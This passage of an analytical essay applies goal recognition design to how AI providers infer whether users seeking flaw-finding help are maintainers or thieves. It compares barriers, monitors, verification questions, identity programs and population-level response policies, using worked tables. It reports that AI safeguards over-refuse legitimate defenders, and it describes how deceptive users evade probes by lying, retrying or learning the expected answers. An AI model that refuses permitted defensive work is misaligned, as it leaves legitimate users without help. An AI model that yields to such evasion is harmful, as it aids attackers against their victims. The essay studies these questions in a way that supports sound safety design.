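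The barrier works this well only on passengers who take shortest paths. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, also consider passengers who may take up to two extra steps. For these passengers, the worst-case distinctiveness is 6 with or without the barrier. A passenger can step to the left of the barrier, walk four steps ahead and step back to the middle, where both gates are two steps away.

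Three barriers bring the figure back to 0. For example, a row of three across the hall would force passengers to walk all the way to one side before going ahead. Even this works only if nobody turns back. A passenger who takes one step left, returns to the entrance and then goes right still arrives in eight steps.

Redesign can also help someone who wants to mislead the observer. A later survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, points out that a passenger with four steps to spare can get around the single barrier by walking to the wrong gate first. With only two spare steps, a passenger bound for the left gate can step right, walk four steps ahead and then go left, which makes the right gate look more likely for the first five of the eight steps. This route was open before the barrier went up, but a false first turn does more damage now because the airport has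 a reason to act on it. However, staying ambiguous now takes two extra steps, which it didn't before.

For an AI system, the equivalent of a barrier is a service that makes people with different goals ask for different things. For example, the provider could return repaired code instead of a list of flaws. The maintainer gets what they wanted in one step, while the thief has to work out the flaws from the repairs, which a skilled thief could probably do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies a similar restriction to security firms that use its models to serve customers. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff review the finished work before customers receive it, and customers never prompt the model or see its raw output.

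A redesign can also add sensors. In a version of the airport where the observer can't see some squares, the single barrier lowers the worst-case distinctiveness only to 1, and one well-placed sensor brings it to 0. A provider that made the repair on its own systems would gain a similar sensor, because it would see whether a repair followed the search for flaws.

People seldom take the shortest path, and Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to allow for this in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They train a neural network to predict an environment's worst-case distinctiveness for a given model of behavior, then change the environment piece by piece in whatever way the network predicts will help most. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made goals easier to recognize. The method can represent people who overvalue immediate rewards, or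 it can copy patterns from data on human choices, but they don't test it on people who are trying to mislead.

Worst-case distinctiveness also does not account for how common each goal is. The survey describes an expected-case measure that weights goals by their prior probability, which would suit a provider better when harmful users are rare.

On a map, the rule against making paths longer protects honest travelers. A provider can't as easily check whether a change to its service makes honest users' work harder. For example, a service that returns only repairs makes work harder for an auditor who needs a list of flaws to report and may not touch the code.

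People may also have good reasons to keep a harmless goal private, such as finding out about an illness. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, show that the same redesign methods can help keep goals private. On a grid laid out like the airport, removing four possible moves forces every traveler on a shortest path to take four steps that reveal nothing about their goal. A provider that redesigns its service to expose goals is also choosing to reduce this privacy for all its users.

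### Choosing what to observe

An observer can also look for evidence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one monitor on a map with two possible goals. If the monitor is on a square that lies on the way to both goals, it will probably detect the agent, but the observer will learn nothing about where the agent is going. A square on the way to only one goal is better, because a monitor there is informative even if it doesn't detect the agent.

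To compare such choices, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the observer can expect to give to the true goal. If the observer gives a goal probability b, that goal is the true one with probability b, so

expected confidence = sum of b² over all goals

Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first, so the expected confidence, meaning the average probability assigned to the agent's true goal, is 0.5. A monitor on the shared square leaves it at 0.5. Now suppose a monitor on the route to the left goal would detect 80 percent of agents going left and 5 percent of those going right. If it goes off, the probability of the left goal rises to 0.94. If it doesn't, the probability of the right goal rises to 0.83. The expected confidence with this monitor is 0.79.

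Zhang and colleagues tested moving observers that could see only a few squares ahead and had to identify which of three possible goals an agent had. An observer succeeded if it ended up giving the true goal a probability above 0.5. One that moved at random and learned only from seeing the agent succeeded in 12 to 28 percent of tasks, depending on grid size and how far away the agent started. One that moved toward the agent's most likely position, and also learned from not seeing the agent, succeeded in 60 to 82 percent. One that planned several moves ahead succeeded in 30 to 86 percent, and did worst when the agent started far away on a large grid.

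Only part of the gain comes from movement. When two methods received the same observations, the one that also used *not* seeing the agent as evidence did better in every setting. A provider could likewise use the requests a user never makes. If most maintainers eventually ask for repairs, a long conversation without such a request is some evidence that repair isn't the goal.

But these experiments assume an agent who is unaware of the observer. An agent who knows where the monitor is can avoid it, and Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial agents to future work.

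### When a question is worth asking

A provider's simplest probe is a clarifying question. A strategic user's answer is evidence only if lying would cost more than it gains:

cost of the false answer > help it would get − help a true answer would get

with everything measured by its value to the person answering.

A provider can make lying harder by asking for proof that a liar can't easily produce. For example, it could ask a user who claims to maintain the payment program to put a particular file on the program's official website. The real maintainer can do this in a minute, but the thief would first have to break into the website.

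A provider can also limit its help to what the user says they want. For example, it can ask whether the user wants the flaws repaired or explained, and then do only what the user chose. A thief who pretends to want repairs gets repairs but no explanation, so the provider doesn't have to believe the answer.

Questions that test knowledge are weaker. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask about the program are thieves, and that 90 percent of the maintainers but only 30 percent of the thieves can answer a question about how shops install it. Suppose also that refusing a maintainer does 1 unit of damage and helping a thief does 19.

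| Policy | Thieves helped | Maintainers refused | Total damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help everyone | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Refuse those who fail the question | 3 | 99 | 156 |
| The same, after most thieves have learned the answer | 9 | 99 | 270 |

The question helps at first, although it turns away about 14 maintainers for every thief. Once 90 percent of the thieves know the answer too, asking it does more harm than not asking. Thieves could learn the answer quickly, because the question shows them what the provider is looking for, and anyone who fails can try again in a new conversation.

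A question also wastes users' time if no answer would change what the provider does. Here, failing the question raises the probability that a user is a thief from 1 percent to 6.6 percent. If the provider refuses only above 10 percent, it would help users whether they passed or failed.

Questions take up harmless users' time and may require information they would prefer to keep private, such as details of their employer's systems. Harmless users who fail to answer well may simply be new to the job. Instead of asking openly, a provider could offer something that only a thief should accept. Keren and colleagues' survey mentions similar work on games, in which the system changes the environment to provoke an opponent into revealing an intention. Using this method on the public would mean testing many harmless people without telling them, and a curious student might take the bait as readily as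 a thief.

### Why a verified identity is evidence

Identity checks can produce a separating equilibrium, in which thieves and maintainers behave differently, even though a passport doesn't show what its owner intends to do. This can happen if being identified is worse for a thief than for a maintainer. The paperwork takes both about as long, but a thief who misuses the help under a real name risks punishment.

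Suppose that access is worth 50 to either person, that applying takes effort worth 5, and that a thief whom the provider traces loses 200. If q is the chance of being traced, the thief gains by applying when

50 − 5 − 200q > 0

which is true when q is below 22.5 percent. The maintainer gains 45 whatever q is, as long as the provider never accuses the maintainer by mistake. Identity checks therefore deter thieves only if the provider can also detect misuse after it has granted access.

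This is probably why the main programs for security workers keep records of what people do. Anthropic requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organizations. OpenAI doesn't automatically let participants use its models without data retention. OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber. The table shows the two companies' terms in late 2026.

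| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | What the company asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work such as code review and incident response | From individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Details of the organization and its intended use |
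| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work, including checks on whether a flaw is real | An identity or business check, a description of the work and secure logins |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and attack tools | Proof of professional work, background checks and stricter account security |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test them, and a review that involves the US government |

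A thief can buy a hardware security key for the same price as a maintainer can, so owning one is weak evidence of good intent. Its main use is to stop a thief from taking over the account of someone the provider already trusts.

For its Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This addresses the case in which a hired tester and a thief use identical commands, although the provider still relies on the organization's word. False statements are a breach of contract under the legal terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application page. A customer that misuses its access must also cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to others, without the usual limits. OpenAI states on the same page that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

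A user's level of access can greatly change what they get from a provider. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, and Blue access, which requires a basic check, raised this only to 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through the higher Red tier, completed 95.0 percent. The test measured only whether the models answered, so it provides no evidence about how many malicious users pass the checks.

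### What verification costs harmless users

The case for such programs starts with the harm that safeguards already do to defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Verification lets some of them avoid these refusals.

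One drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people have to show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them and shares them only with its fraud prevention partners or where the law requires it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed its decision after users objected.

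ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how long the vendor keeps the data. It also cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about concentrating sensitive identity data with vendors. This objection applies even if everyone handling the data acts in good faith, because a vendor that holds many people's passports is an attractive target for thieves.

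Other people can't get access at all. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't explain or overturn a failed identity check. After its own technical error, the company removed some individuals' access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Individuals normally can't apply for Red, so independent researchers don't get fewer refusals from the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's Red Team tier is also closed to individuals. To qualify, a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers.

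An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists further grounds for rejecting an organization, including the legal environment where it operates and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria may be sensible ways to limit the risk that the capabilities spread, but they provide little evidence of the individual applicant's goals.

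Verification can hurt harmless users who don't verify themselves. Suppose that 1 percent of users are harmful, and that half of the harmless users verify themselves but only 2 percent of the harmful ones do. The harmful share falls to 0.04 percent among verified users and rises to 1.9 percent among the rest. A provider that refuses any group whose harmful share is above 1.5 percent would have helped everyone before the program began. Afterward, it would refuse all unverified users, including half of the harmless ones, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

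People also disagree about who should decide which customers get access to a model. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that in June 2026 OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the US government had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. A government may know about threats a company can't see, but it can also favor or exclude applicants for reasons unrelated to how they would use a model.

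### Judging the answer instead of the person

A provider can avoid much of this by making its answer depend less on who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method, which trains a model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. Earlier training taught models to choose between helping and refusing. In the new method, the model first learns from examples to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. Indirect help can also earn a reward, which encourages the model to offer a safer alternative when it can't safely do what a user asks.

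This training made answers to dual-use requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures, and substantially increased helpfulness. These results appeared both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5, which had the training, with the refusal-trained o3. Human and automated evaluations consistently favored the new training. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused the improvements, because GPT-5 is also a newer model than o3.

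Under this approach, the provider considers what anyone could do with an answer. The thief and the maintainer get the same answer, so the thief gains nothing by inventing a purpose. But the provider still has to judge how dangerous the answer is, and the theorems about output filters suggest that some harms are too hard to recognize in advance. A patient user might also collect several partial answers that are safe individually but dangerous together, so the provider still needs to monitor across conversations.

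### One response for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models includes a related exercise, in which the model imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. When harmful and harmless users send the same messages, this is the best decision available, because the provider can't make its response depend on the sender's goal.

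If p is the share of senders who are harmful, a response is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × benefit to a harmless sender − p × harm from a harmful sender

The provider should choose the response with the highest value. Choosing at random between responses can't do better, since it only averages their values.

The table works this out for the payment program, with invented figures for benefit and harm.

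| Response | Benefit if harmless | Harm if harmful | Value at p = 0.1% | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on securing such programs | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| The flaws, with repairs | 0.9 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| The flaws, with working attacks | 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | −0.01 | −4.05 |

When 1 in 1,000 senders is a thief, the provider should give the fullest answer. At 1 in 100, it should give the flaws with their repairs, and at 1 in 20, it should give only general advice. Refusal is the best response when more than about 29 percent of senders are thieves.

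A provider that could only refuse or give the fullest answer would refuse everyone at 1 percent and gain nothing. With the intermediate responses, it gains 0.69 per sender, compared with 0.99 if it knew every sender's goal. Intermediate responses also reduce the loss from errors in the estimates. At 1 percent, general advice would become the better choice only if the list with repairs did about two and a half times the estimated harm, and near that point the two are worth almost the same.

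The calculation has to use the senders the policy will attract. If word spreads that the provider reveals flaws and the share of thieves rises from 1 to 3 percent, the list with repairs is worth only 0.27, less than the 0.36 for general advice. A provider that bases its policy on last year's users can therefore reveal too much.

Some security workers will object that this treats them as the average of a group of strangers. The maintainer may need a working attack to show that a flaw is real, but is refused help because other people might misuse it. An honest explanation doesn't change this if a thief could have written the same one. The complaint is fair, but under full pooling any exception for the maintainer also applies to the thief. The maintainer can leave that pool only by adding something that thieves find hard to copy, such as a verified identity, which puts them in a pool with fewer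 thieves.

The thieves' victims could make the opposite objection. If 1 percent of senders are thieves, a company following the best policy knowingly gives the flaws to 10 thieves in every 1,000 senders. After a break-in, the company may find that harder to defend than a refusal, even if refusing would have left 990 maintainers without the repairs that prevent other break-ins.

Neither objection applies to people who reveal a harmful goal in their message, because the provider can refuse them without refusing anyone else. Anthropic, for example, prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier of its program, however thoroughly it has verified the sender.
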